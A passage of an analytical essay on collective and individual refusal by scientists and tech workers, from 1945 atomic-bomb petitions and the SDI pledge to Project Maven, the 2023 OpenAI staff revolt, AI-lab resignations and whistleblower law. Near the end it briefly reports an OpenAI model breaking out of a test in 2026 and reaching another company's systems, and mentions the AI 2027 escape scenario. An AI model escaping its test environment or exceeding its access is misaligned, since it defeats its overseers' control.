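The decision had also moved from a few officials to Congress, where several hundred people had a vote and opponents could present their case directly instead of having Compton summarise it. The experts were still divided, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence at first supported the May-Johnson bill. Their opinion had helped to settle the question of a demonstration in June 1945, but in October their colleagues could contradict them in public the same week.

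The scientists also had more time to influence the atomic energy law than they'd had to influence the use of the bomb. Congress spent ten months on the law, whereas Szilard finished his petition less than three weeks before Hiroshima. Their request was easier to grant in 1946, because legislators could agree without risking a longer war and had a specific bill, McMahon's, to support. The scientists could also speak with authority about how secrecy rules would affect research, while in 1945 they had been guessing about the Japanese cabinet.

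Finally, the scientists could leave. With the war over, many were going back to universities, and the government needed some of them to stay or return. A law that threatened physicists with prison for a careless conversation would have made recruitment harder. Hirschman expected the possibility of exit to strengthen voice in this situation, though it is difficult to say how much the scientists' ability to leave influenced any particular senator.

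### Rotblat and the dissenters compared

| Outcome | Rotblat's exit in 1944 | Franck Report and petitions, 1945 | Scientists' campaign, 1945–46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the project | No effect | No effect | No effect; the new commission went on making bombs |
| Delaying it | A few hours at most, unless his work was on the critical path | None known | None known |
| Redirecting the research | None known | None known | Research came under civilian managers, but weapons remained a priority |
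| Changing how the result was used | None known | None known; the plan to tell Stalin came through the Scientific Panel | Civilians took custody of the bombs, and the armed forces needed the president's order to receive them |
| Changing the rules for later projects | Little for forty years; his later work with Pugwash probably did not depend on leaving early | Little at first; the published Franck Report later supported the campaign | Helped to replace the May-Johnson bill with the Atomic Energy Act |

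Leaving the project, as well as staying, contributed to the results in the last column, because a number of the campaigners were returning to universities by then. Those who had stayed at Chicago, unlike Rotblat, had a document from June 1945 proving that they had objected before Hiroshima. The consequences for them were modest. The Army later drew up lists that marked each signer of the Szilard petition as "important" or "not important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. The purpose may have been retaliation, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge.

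## When many refuse together: missile defence, Project Maven and the OpenAI staff revolt

None of the 1945 petitions against using the atomic bomb included a threat to stop work. Forty years later, thousands of American scientists publicly promised to take no money from a weapons programme. In 2018, nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a military contract and about a dozen resigned. In November 2023, almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave for Microsoft.

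### The pledge against missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a large research programme on lasers, particle beams and interceptor rockets. Its office for basic research began recruiting at universities in the spring of 1985 and soon received about 3,000 inquiries.

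The office's director, James Ionson, reportedly said that academic participation would give SDI prestige and encourage Congress to fund it more generously. MIT's president, Paul Gray, called this a manipulative attempt to get an endorsement from the universities, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. Ionson later called the idea that he had been seeking campus support "absolute garbage", Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*.

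In mid-June 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. An early version, printed in Physics Today, argued that both the programme and its political acceptance depended on scientists taking part. A later text, reproduced by the American Physical Society, warned that researchers who joined would lend their institution's name to the programme and give it legitimacy. The organisers therefore wanted to withhold approval as well as labour, and Ionson's reported remark suggested that this approval had value.

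By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the petition, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By the organisers' count, signers were a majority in 59 physics departments. A 1986 report reprinted in Optica's *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN* said that 57% of professors in the top 20 physics departments had signed. At Illinois, where two physicists had started a similar petition that later merged with Cornell's, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September 1985, Physics Today reported. *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported that 42 of 56 physicists at Princeton had signed.

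The researchers whose refusal would have hurt the missile defence programme most had the strongest reasons not to sign. A cosmologist gave up very little by refusing SDI money, while someone who built microwave devices might have given up a laboratory. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, mostly in fields such as device physics and particle beams. One Cornell engineer, J.R. Shealy, took the money to grow semiconductor crystals, and for him SDI had little to do with shooting down missiles.

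The pledge could not have left SDI short of researchers in any case. Weapons and Warfare's *The Iron Triangle* says that universities received only 2.3% of the $7.6 billion spent on SDI between March 1983 and June 1986, in contracts averaging $1 million. That is about $175 million, or 175 contracts. Ionson's office had 3,000 inquiries, so it could have lost nine in ten and still had more interested researchers than contracts. Most of the money went to defence contractors and federal laboratories, whose staff had not pledged anything.

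Critics at those laboratories wrote a separate letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, but it did not commit anyone to refuse work. A professor could turn down one sponsor and keep her job, whereas laboratory employees seldom controlled where their funding came from, so a pledge might have meant promising to resign.

### What the pledge did to the programme

Congress gave SDI much less than Reagan asked for. Physics Today's *SDI* put the shortfall at $901 million for the 1986 fiscal year and nearly $1.9 billion for 1987. Managers shelved space-based lasers and cut back work on electromagnetic guns. But the programme received about $3.5 billion for 1987, more than twice its 1985 budget.

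The pledge probably had little to do with this. Congress made the first of those cuts in 1985, when the petition was only a few months old. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought SDI was failing for technical, strategic, financial and above all political reasons, and the magazine's long account of its troubles did not mention the pledge. In May 1986, 49 senators complained in a letter that SDI was heading for a premature decision and that its budget had grown faster than the technology. The pledge's organisers held a press conference in Washington that month. They may have encouraged a few senators, but any sceptical budget committee could have raised the same objections.

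The pledge probably did more to establish what physicists thought. The physicist Pierre Hohenberg said some SDI officials had been describing their opponents as outside the scientific mainstream. That claim was hard to maintain once most professors in the leading departments had signed. A rival committee in favour of SDI had about 90 scientists. The missile defence office replied that the signers were a small percentage of all technical people and that very little SDI work was basic research. Both points were fair, but they were about whether SDI could manage without the signers, not whether the signers were right.

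A survey is a better guide to physicists' views than the pledge, since people may have felt pressure to sign or not to. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, had a polling firm interview 549 randomly chosen physicists. They called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%, which the signers had pledged not to do. The outcome was closer to the survey than to the pledge, since Congress kept funding research and the country never deployed the shield. After the Cold War, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton reduced the programme to a mainly ground-based regional system.

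### Google leaves Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract to help the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Many employees learned of it only the following February. They petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (News First, *Google employees resign over Pentagon contract*, 2018). Nearly 4,000 people had signed by mid-May (Gizmodo, 2018), which was under 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

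About a dozen employees resigned, and many of them explained why in a document that circulated inside the company. One told Gizmodo that leaving was the strongest statement he or she could make. At that point the protests seemed to have achieved little. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

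Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Without the backlash, Google would very probably have renewed the contract. It is much less clear what the dozen resignations contributed. They came less than three weeks before the announcement and made the news, but so did the petition. Outside academics and campaigners were protesting too, and the backlash Greene cited includes all of these.

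Google could also afford to give in. Executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, although The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was only about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue, and a company that competes for scarce engineers may lose more than that if they no longer want to work there. One employee who resigned had decided they could no longer recommend Google to anyone.

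A week after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the petition had asked for, because it left Google free to do other military work, but it affected at least one later decision. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

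### What became of Maven and of the promise

The Pentagon did not need Google. The company had defended its role by saying it supplied only open-source software, which the military could have kept using without Google's help. Maven already had a main contractor, ECS Federal, and several other subcontractors, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Palantir, a data-analysis company whose executives argued publicly that technology firms should help the US military, became the most important of the companies that continued the work. In Williams's story, the weapons job George refuses goes to a chemist with fewer scruples and more zeal, and something similar seems to have happened here.

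In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend its version, the Maven Smart System, to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's head of AI as saying it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary had ordered officials to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

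Google's departure may have delayed Maven by some months in 2019, while other companies learned what its engineers already knew, but any delay had no visible effect by the time of the Iran war. The staff who had objected also gave up any influence they might have had over the system. If Google had stayed, it might have insisted on stricter human review, although its later conduct gives little reason to think so.

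Google's refusal of weapons work did not last either. It took a share of another large Pentagon cloud contract at the end of 2022, and in February 2025 it deleted its promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest when news of the likely deal leaked, and about a thousand eventually signed. Management told staff it was proud to work with the military, and kept the contract. Turner, who had lobbied against the deal for two months, writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in.

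*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) examines why the protest failed this time. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that the company had learned from it. Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, making it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs had made people more afraid for their jobs. The protest was also smaller, at about 0.5% of a much larger workforce. In 2018 refusing had meant giving up one small contract, but by 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing the same terms. Google was one of eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), so its managers could argue that the military would have its AI with or without Google.

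The Maven protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but the project continued. Employees learned that a company could give way, and managers learned how to make a repeat less likely. The staff had won a published promise, which management could remove at any time. A contract term or a law would have been harder to undo.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit then controlled OpenAI's business, and the directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to shareholders. They were entitled to remove him. The company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day.

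Over the weekend investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Negotiations failed, and on Sunday night the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

On Monday the staff published a letter demanding that all the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise they might leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them all of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to remove Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would come back. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed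 on the board, and two new members joined.

The order of events suggests that the threat mattered. On Sunday night the board was still holding out against its investors and its largest partner. By Tuesday night it had given way. The change in between was the letter, along with the offer of jobs that made it credible. Their effects can't be separated, since few people would have signed without somewhere to go.

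With more than nine-tenths of the staff gone, the board would have had almost no one to run the company's models. It could not have replaced 700 people with the same knowledge even in a year. Gradual departures would have been less of a threat, because the board could have filled some posts and persuaded some people to stay.

The staff also had very little to lose by moving to Microsoft together. They would have kept their colleagues and managers, and with them the experience of working together, which the inventors studied by Jaravel and colleagues lost when a collaborator died. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to much of its technology. In Gehlbach's model of bargaining, members do well when leaving would be good for them and bad for the leaders. OpenAI's staff could leave for something nearly as good as staying, and the board would have been left with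 almost nothing of value.

The short deadline helped too. The signers threatened to leave imminently, and customers were already looking at other suppliers. The directors had no time to publish a fuller explanation or find out how many signers would actually leave. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure to sign and did not much want to work for Microsoft. With a month, the board might have discovered this and refused the signers' demands.

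None of this slowed the development of AI. The board gave in, and OpenAI carried on under Altman. If the board had refused, most of the same people would have done similar work at Microsoft after a few weeks of disruption. The threat mainly affected who could stop the work. OpenAI's founders had given the board the power to overrule commercial interests, and the staff showed that the board could not use that power to remove a popular chief executive.

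An outside law firm's review in 2024 concluded that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. Many of the staff who signed cared about safety and thought the board had acted recklessly, so they were not simply choosing speed over safety. Some of them left over safety in the year after the revolt, but by then the directors most likely to listen to them had gone.

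### Why it is hard to organise a refusal

When many people refuse together, fewer are left to replace them, and outsiders can judge the objection by how many share it. Refusing together also protects the objectors, because managers find it harder to punish a thousand signers than one.

Collective refusal faces what economists call the free-rider problem, because everyone who wants the refusal to succeed benefits from it, including those who take no part. Suppose that 400 people at a laboratory want it to cancel a contract, and each would give up $20,000 to see that happen. The laboratory will cancel if 100 of them resign, which would cost each of those people $60,000. Cancellation is worth $8 million to the group and the resignations would cost $6 million, so the group would gain $2 million. But if one more resignation raises the chance of success by a percentage point, it is worth only $200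 to the person who resigns. If they all consider only their own interests, nobody will resign.

The problem is weaker for people who act on conscience, because a researcher who thinks a project could kill thousands of people may value a one-percentage-point change in its chances at far more than $60,000. But few people act this way, and some of them have families to support. At Google, more than 300 people signed the petition for every one who resigned. Granovetter's thresholds help explain why the number of signatories can grow quickly once enough colleagues have joined, but some people have to sign before many others have.

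The organisers of the missile defence pledge partly avoided the problem by asking for something most academics could easily give. They also relied on academics caring what their colleagues thought of them, which was delicate in a university. In Ruina's *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, an academic who was deeply worried about SDI still urged caution about pressuring colleagues over research money. Officials could also make signing riskier. Donald Hicks, a senior defence official, told the Senate that he was not keen to see Pentagon money go to people who were outspoken in rejecting its aims, even for basic research.

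OpenAI's employees hardly faced a free-rider problem. Many owned shares in the company and expected to sell some soon, in a deal that valued it at about $86 billion. If the company collapsed, those shares could become worthless. Each employee therefore had a private reason to want Altman back, and signing was less risky than being one of the few who had not. The threat was nearly unanimous partly because the signers were protecting their own jobs and savings.

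Researchers who want to slow a technology down have the opposite incentives. Success would probably make their shares worth less, and most of the benefit would go to people who had never heard of them. They also have no equivalent of Microsoft, whose willingness to hire OpenAI's staff did most to make the staff's threat credible. A rival company might well hire 700 of them, but then the work would continue there. Universities and safety institutes would not continue it, but they couldn't take in so many people at anything like the same pay.

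A refusal at one company also leaves its competitors free to go on. The Tech Workers Coalition, an ally of the Maven protesters, saw this in April 2018 when it asked IBM and Amazon as well as Google to refuse military work. IBM and Amazon did not agree. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter to the US government, which could bind all the companies at once.

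## Resignations from AI labs up to August 2026

OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to leave together in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. But most researchers who have left a frontier AI lab over an objection did so alone or in a small group, and the company could usually carry on without them. To judge the effect of such a departure, it helps to ask what the researcher gave up, what they told outsiders, what the company did next, and whether it would have done the same anyway.

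### The OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, had helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the group had seen models improve steadily with more data and computing power, and had expected this to continue until the models affected the whole economy and national security. OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted this forecast, but the group thought they were not serious enough about building such systems safely. Amodei still declined to go into detail four years later, so outsiders learned little about OpenAI from his departure.

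The main effect of Dario Amodei's departure from OpenAI was to create a competitor, Anthropic. Amodei defends this by pointing to what Anthropic did. It paid for research into what happens inside AI models that had no commercial value at the time, and published it for others to use. It held back the first version of its model, Claude, for about six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was also the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and Amodei says the other companies followed within a few months.

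Anthropic's scaling policy is the best evidence that leaving changed what other labs did. Anthropic published it in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar policy that December. But the British government had asked the leading labs to set out their safety policies before a summit in November, so the labs would probably have written policies without Anthropic's example, though perhaps vaguer ones.

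Critics say that Anthropic sped up the race it was founded to make safer. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* says the company arguably studies how models could go wrong more than anyone, yet pushes just as aggressively towards the next, potentially more dangerous one. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed to release ChatGPT within weeks after hearing that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, Anthropic hurried OpenAI, the company its founders had left, simply by existing, despite its restraint with Claude.

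Amodei called the years since 2020 almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI, but it is a poor experiment because each company reacts to the other. It is also unclear what would have happened if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI. They would have kept improving its models, and Google would still have been a serious rival. Anyone's estimate of the effect is a guess, and mine is that the departure slowed OpenAI a little at first, then probably sped up the whole field by attracting money and people to another frontier lab.

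### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google in May 2023, aged 75. Turner writes that he left to warn about the dangers without considering Google's interests. Hinton also said he was ready to retire and that Google had acted responsibly. He gave up much less than a younger researcher would have, and he disclosed no secrets, because he was worried about progress that anyone could see.

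No one has traced any change at Google to Hinton, but his resignation gained him an audience, and he kept using it. In 2025 he criticised Google for reversing its position on military AI, and CyberScoop lists him among those who called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

Resigning helped Hinton reach people who don't read open letters, because a famous scientist quitting to warn that AI posed a risk of human extinction was a much better news story. But nobody had to resign to give that warning. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying the same thing in the month Hinton left Google, as did Hinton himself. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, became about as prominent a critic while remaining a university professor.

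### Leike, Sutskever and the promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, six months after the staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back.

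Sutskever's and Leike's parting messages gave opposite impressions of safety at OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that Sutskever was confident OpenAI would safely build artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. His message alone would have given outsiders no reason to worry. But Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time.

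Leike also said that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported that OpenAI had never given the team the fifth of its computing power that it had promised, and had repeatedly refused requests for much less. This was useful to know because OpenAI had won praise for the promise and outsiders had no way to check it. The team still did not get the computing power, and OpenAI dissolved it that same week and moved its work into other research groups.

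Leike and Sutskever may have hastened the end of their team by leaving, but it was already in trouble because it could not get the resources it had been promised. OpenAI has also closed a safety-related team whose leader did not leave. Tech Brew reports that in February 2026 the company dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose head, Joshua Achiam, stayed on as chief futurist.

Less than two weeks after Leike's message, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat describes this as an attempt to answer concerns that the two departures had fuelled. Many of the members already sat on OpenAI's board, and the company said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model. That September, OpenAI removed Altman from the committee and gave the members power to delay a release. The departures did not delay the model, but they probably contributed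 to the committee's creation, although OpenAI was also facing other criticism at the time.

Leike and Sutskever both stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in June. Their moves took two researchers away from OpenAI, which matters to someone worried mainly about that company. But they mostly moved researchers around within the field, so they did less to address worries about the technology itself.

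### Kokotajlo and the non-disparagement agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that also forbade them to mention its existence. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, which put shares worth nearly $2 million at risk. Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, the same week that Leike and Sutskever left. Altman apologised the next day, and within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their shares or enforce the non-disparagement terms.

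No other departure from an AI lab has had such a clear effect. OpenAI had used the terms for years and abandoned them within a week of the Vox article, with no sign that it had planned to. But his resignation alone had changed nothing in the month before the article. His refusal to sign left him free to talk, other people gave Vox documents, and two famous departures already had people asking why safety researchers were leaving. Someone else might have exposed the agreement later, though the rule against mentioning it had worked well until then.

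OpenAI also had little to lose by giving way, since the terms were embarrassing and of doubtful legality, and dropping them did not delay a product. Google similarly dropped its lifelong gag for new staff but kept the military contracts that Sofia Liguori had resigned over. Companies seem more willing to change their departure terms than the work that prompts people to resign.

### Brundage, Sharma and Hitzig

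Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither the world nor any frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and he was not accusing OpenAI of a particular failure. The company dispersed his team. In 2026 he launched an institute to promote independent audits of frontier AI companies, which he could hardly have run while working for one. The institute may eventually influence the rules, but no one can trace anything OpenAI did at the time to his leaving.

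Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, was one of two researchers who left AI labs within days of each other in February 2026. In a two-page public letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several interconnected crises, and said that he had constantly felt pressure to set aside what mattered most and that he planned to study poetry. The letter described no test, decision or broken rule, so readers could not check it and Anthropic had nothing specific to answer. Readers could learn more from a report Anthropic published that week, in which the company found its newest model more susceptible to harmful misuse, including some support for work on chemical weapons.

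Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, gave a warning that was easier to act on. She wrote in the New York Times that she feared people had confided in the chatbot with unusual candour and that advertising income would tempt the company to break its own rules. OpenAI had said that it would label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, and it went ahead with them. Her article gave users and regulators a specific promise to hold the company to, although she had not prompted OpenAI to make it.

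Tech Brew grouped both resignations with those of Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI. Wu and Ba left with friendly farewells, and Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Counting their departures as warnings would overstate the evidence, because a run of departures in one week gives outsiders much less reason for alarm if half the people left for other reasons.

### The military contracts of 2026

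In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI secured a Pentagon contract within hours, according to AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). After criticism, Altman said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans.

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on 7 March after 16 months leading its work on robotics and consumer hardware, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal* reports that she thought the company had agreed to the deal too quickly and that she was concerned about surveillance without judicial oversight, among other things. OpenAI did restrict surveillance, but her resignation could not have prompted the change,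 because Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, had reported the renegotiation four days before she left. If she influenced it, she did so by objecting while she was still at the company.

At Google, Alex Turner tried to use the threat of other people resigning as leverage. He judged that the company would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would care about losing ten who were hard to replace, or perhaps only one. He was thinking of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes a lunch at which he hoped to persuade Dean to threaten to leave. Dean had already signed a pledge in 2018 against supporting lethal autonomous weapons, and he agreed to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic.

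Turner also wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and ways to oversee the military's use of the models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to Turner. Google signed the contract a few weeks later. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no power to veto lawful uses. As written, those limits are better than none, but it is hard to see how Google could enforce them.

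Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have won some binding limits in the contract. That inference is weak, because Google's managers might have refused even Dean, particularly since OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). Dean left in August 2026 with three colleagues to start a company. Google's chief executive had held several meetings to try to keep them, so Dean apparently did have leverage. But he said they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up, and no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon.

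Turner left on 9 June and was unemployed when he wrote about it, whereas Leike had joined a rival lab. TechRadar reported that René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also resigned over the deal and told colleagues in a letter that management had lost its moral compass. Google kept the contract. Turner thinks his campaign may have made the Pentagon more hesitant before the signing, but he offers no evidence that his leaving changed anything afterwards.

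### What former staff told the public

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that they have little obligation to share, and that ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much because it protects reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks are legal. They asked the companies for four things:

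- No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation against people's shares or other earned benefits.
- An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Freedom to discuss risks openly, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
- No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

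Eight of the letter's thirteen signatories had left the company they were writing about. Of the five current employees, the four at OpenAI signed anonymously, and only Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind, gave his name. Former employees seem to have found it easier to object openly, though Nanda's signature shows that leaving wasn't necessary.

OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in May, before the letter was published, so the letter can't have caused that change. No frontier lab has publicly accepted all four demands. The letter's more lasting contribution was probably its argument that the law should protect warnings about dangers that break no law. Lawmakers soon took up that argument.

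In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to restructure. They opposed letting the non-profit give up control of the business, and said OpenAI's leaders had used the promise of non-profit control to recruit them. Only insiders could describe how managers had talked to staff about non-profit control. Several of the twelve had also signed the Right to Warn letter, and they might have kept quiet if OpenAI had still been able to threaten their shares.

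The following month OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. The company credited its talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to block the plan. Musk was also suing to stop it, and charities and academics were campaigning publicly against it. The former employees' evidence may have made the officials more determined, but its effect cannot be reliably separated from that of the other pressures. The restructuring that OpenAI completed that October still gave investors much of what they wanted.

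In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, improve very quickly and may escape human control. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Kokotajlo had published a similar forecast in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so he did not need to work there or resign to write one. But far fewer people read the earlier forecast. His time at OpenAI, and the money he had been willing to lose, gave politicians and journalists a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously.

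### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, the first American law written for insiders at frontier labs, has protected some of them since 1 January 2026, LAist reported. According to Greenberg Traurig, it bars companies from using contracts to stop employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. That goes further than OpenAI's retreat in 2024, which was a decision one company made and could have reversed.

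Only some safety staff are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that any employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself. For example, if a large lab publishes a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risks, an engineer who knows the statement is misleading can tell the state attorney general. Large labs must also give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the complaints to the board every quarter.

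The law would have done little for most of the people who resigned. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from a short list of causes, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes control. Hitzig's worry about advertising would not count, and Kalinowski's and Turner's worries would run into an exception for lawful activity by the federal government. Leike's complaint about priorities would have been too general unless he could tie it to a specific danger or a broken commitment that the law covers. The law would not have protected any of them for going to the press, which is how OpenAI's non-disparagement terms came to light.

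Penalties are small too. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, and the employee can sue for damages. The state has no clear power to make a company change a dangerous but legal practice. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey in which none of the frontier lab employees surveyed were confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. San Francisco Public Press notes that the governor's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

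The federal proposal is broader. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, even if it breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test in 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Under current law, it's unclear whether an employee who had warned the government beforehand would have been protected.

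Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill would also require a whistleblower to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to a token response. The bill doesn't clearly protect an employee's unvested shares, or outside evaluators who test a lab's models without a paid contract. It doesn't protect public disclosure either, even if every official channel has failed.

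The evidence linking the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to the departures is fairly good. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's agreements, and Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, gives restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. Grassley had championed whistleblowers for decades and might have proposed something eventually, but Kokotajlo and the others gave him a specific abuse to legislate against.

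The bill protects nobody until it passes, however, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* records no action on it since it was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate's had got no further than committee. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that wider Senate talks on AI safety had stalled in September. A separate House draft also contains whistleblower protections, but it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year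 preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The argument for staying

People who work on safety inside the labs often say they can do things there that they could not do anywhere else. They can study the most capable models before release, use computing power that no university can afford, and speak to the people who make the decisions. Hassabis has said he wanted a seat at the table so he could help decide safety issues when they came up.

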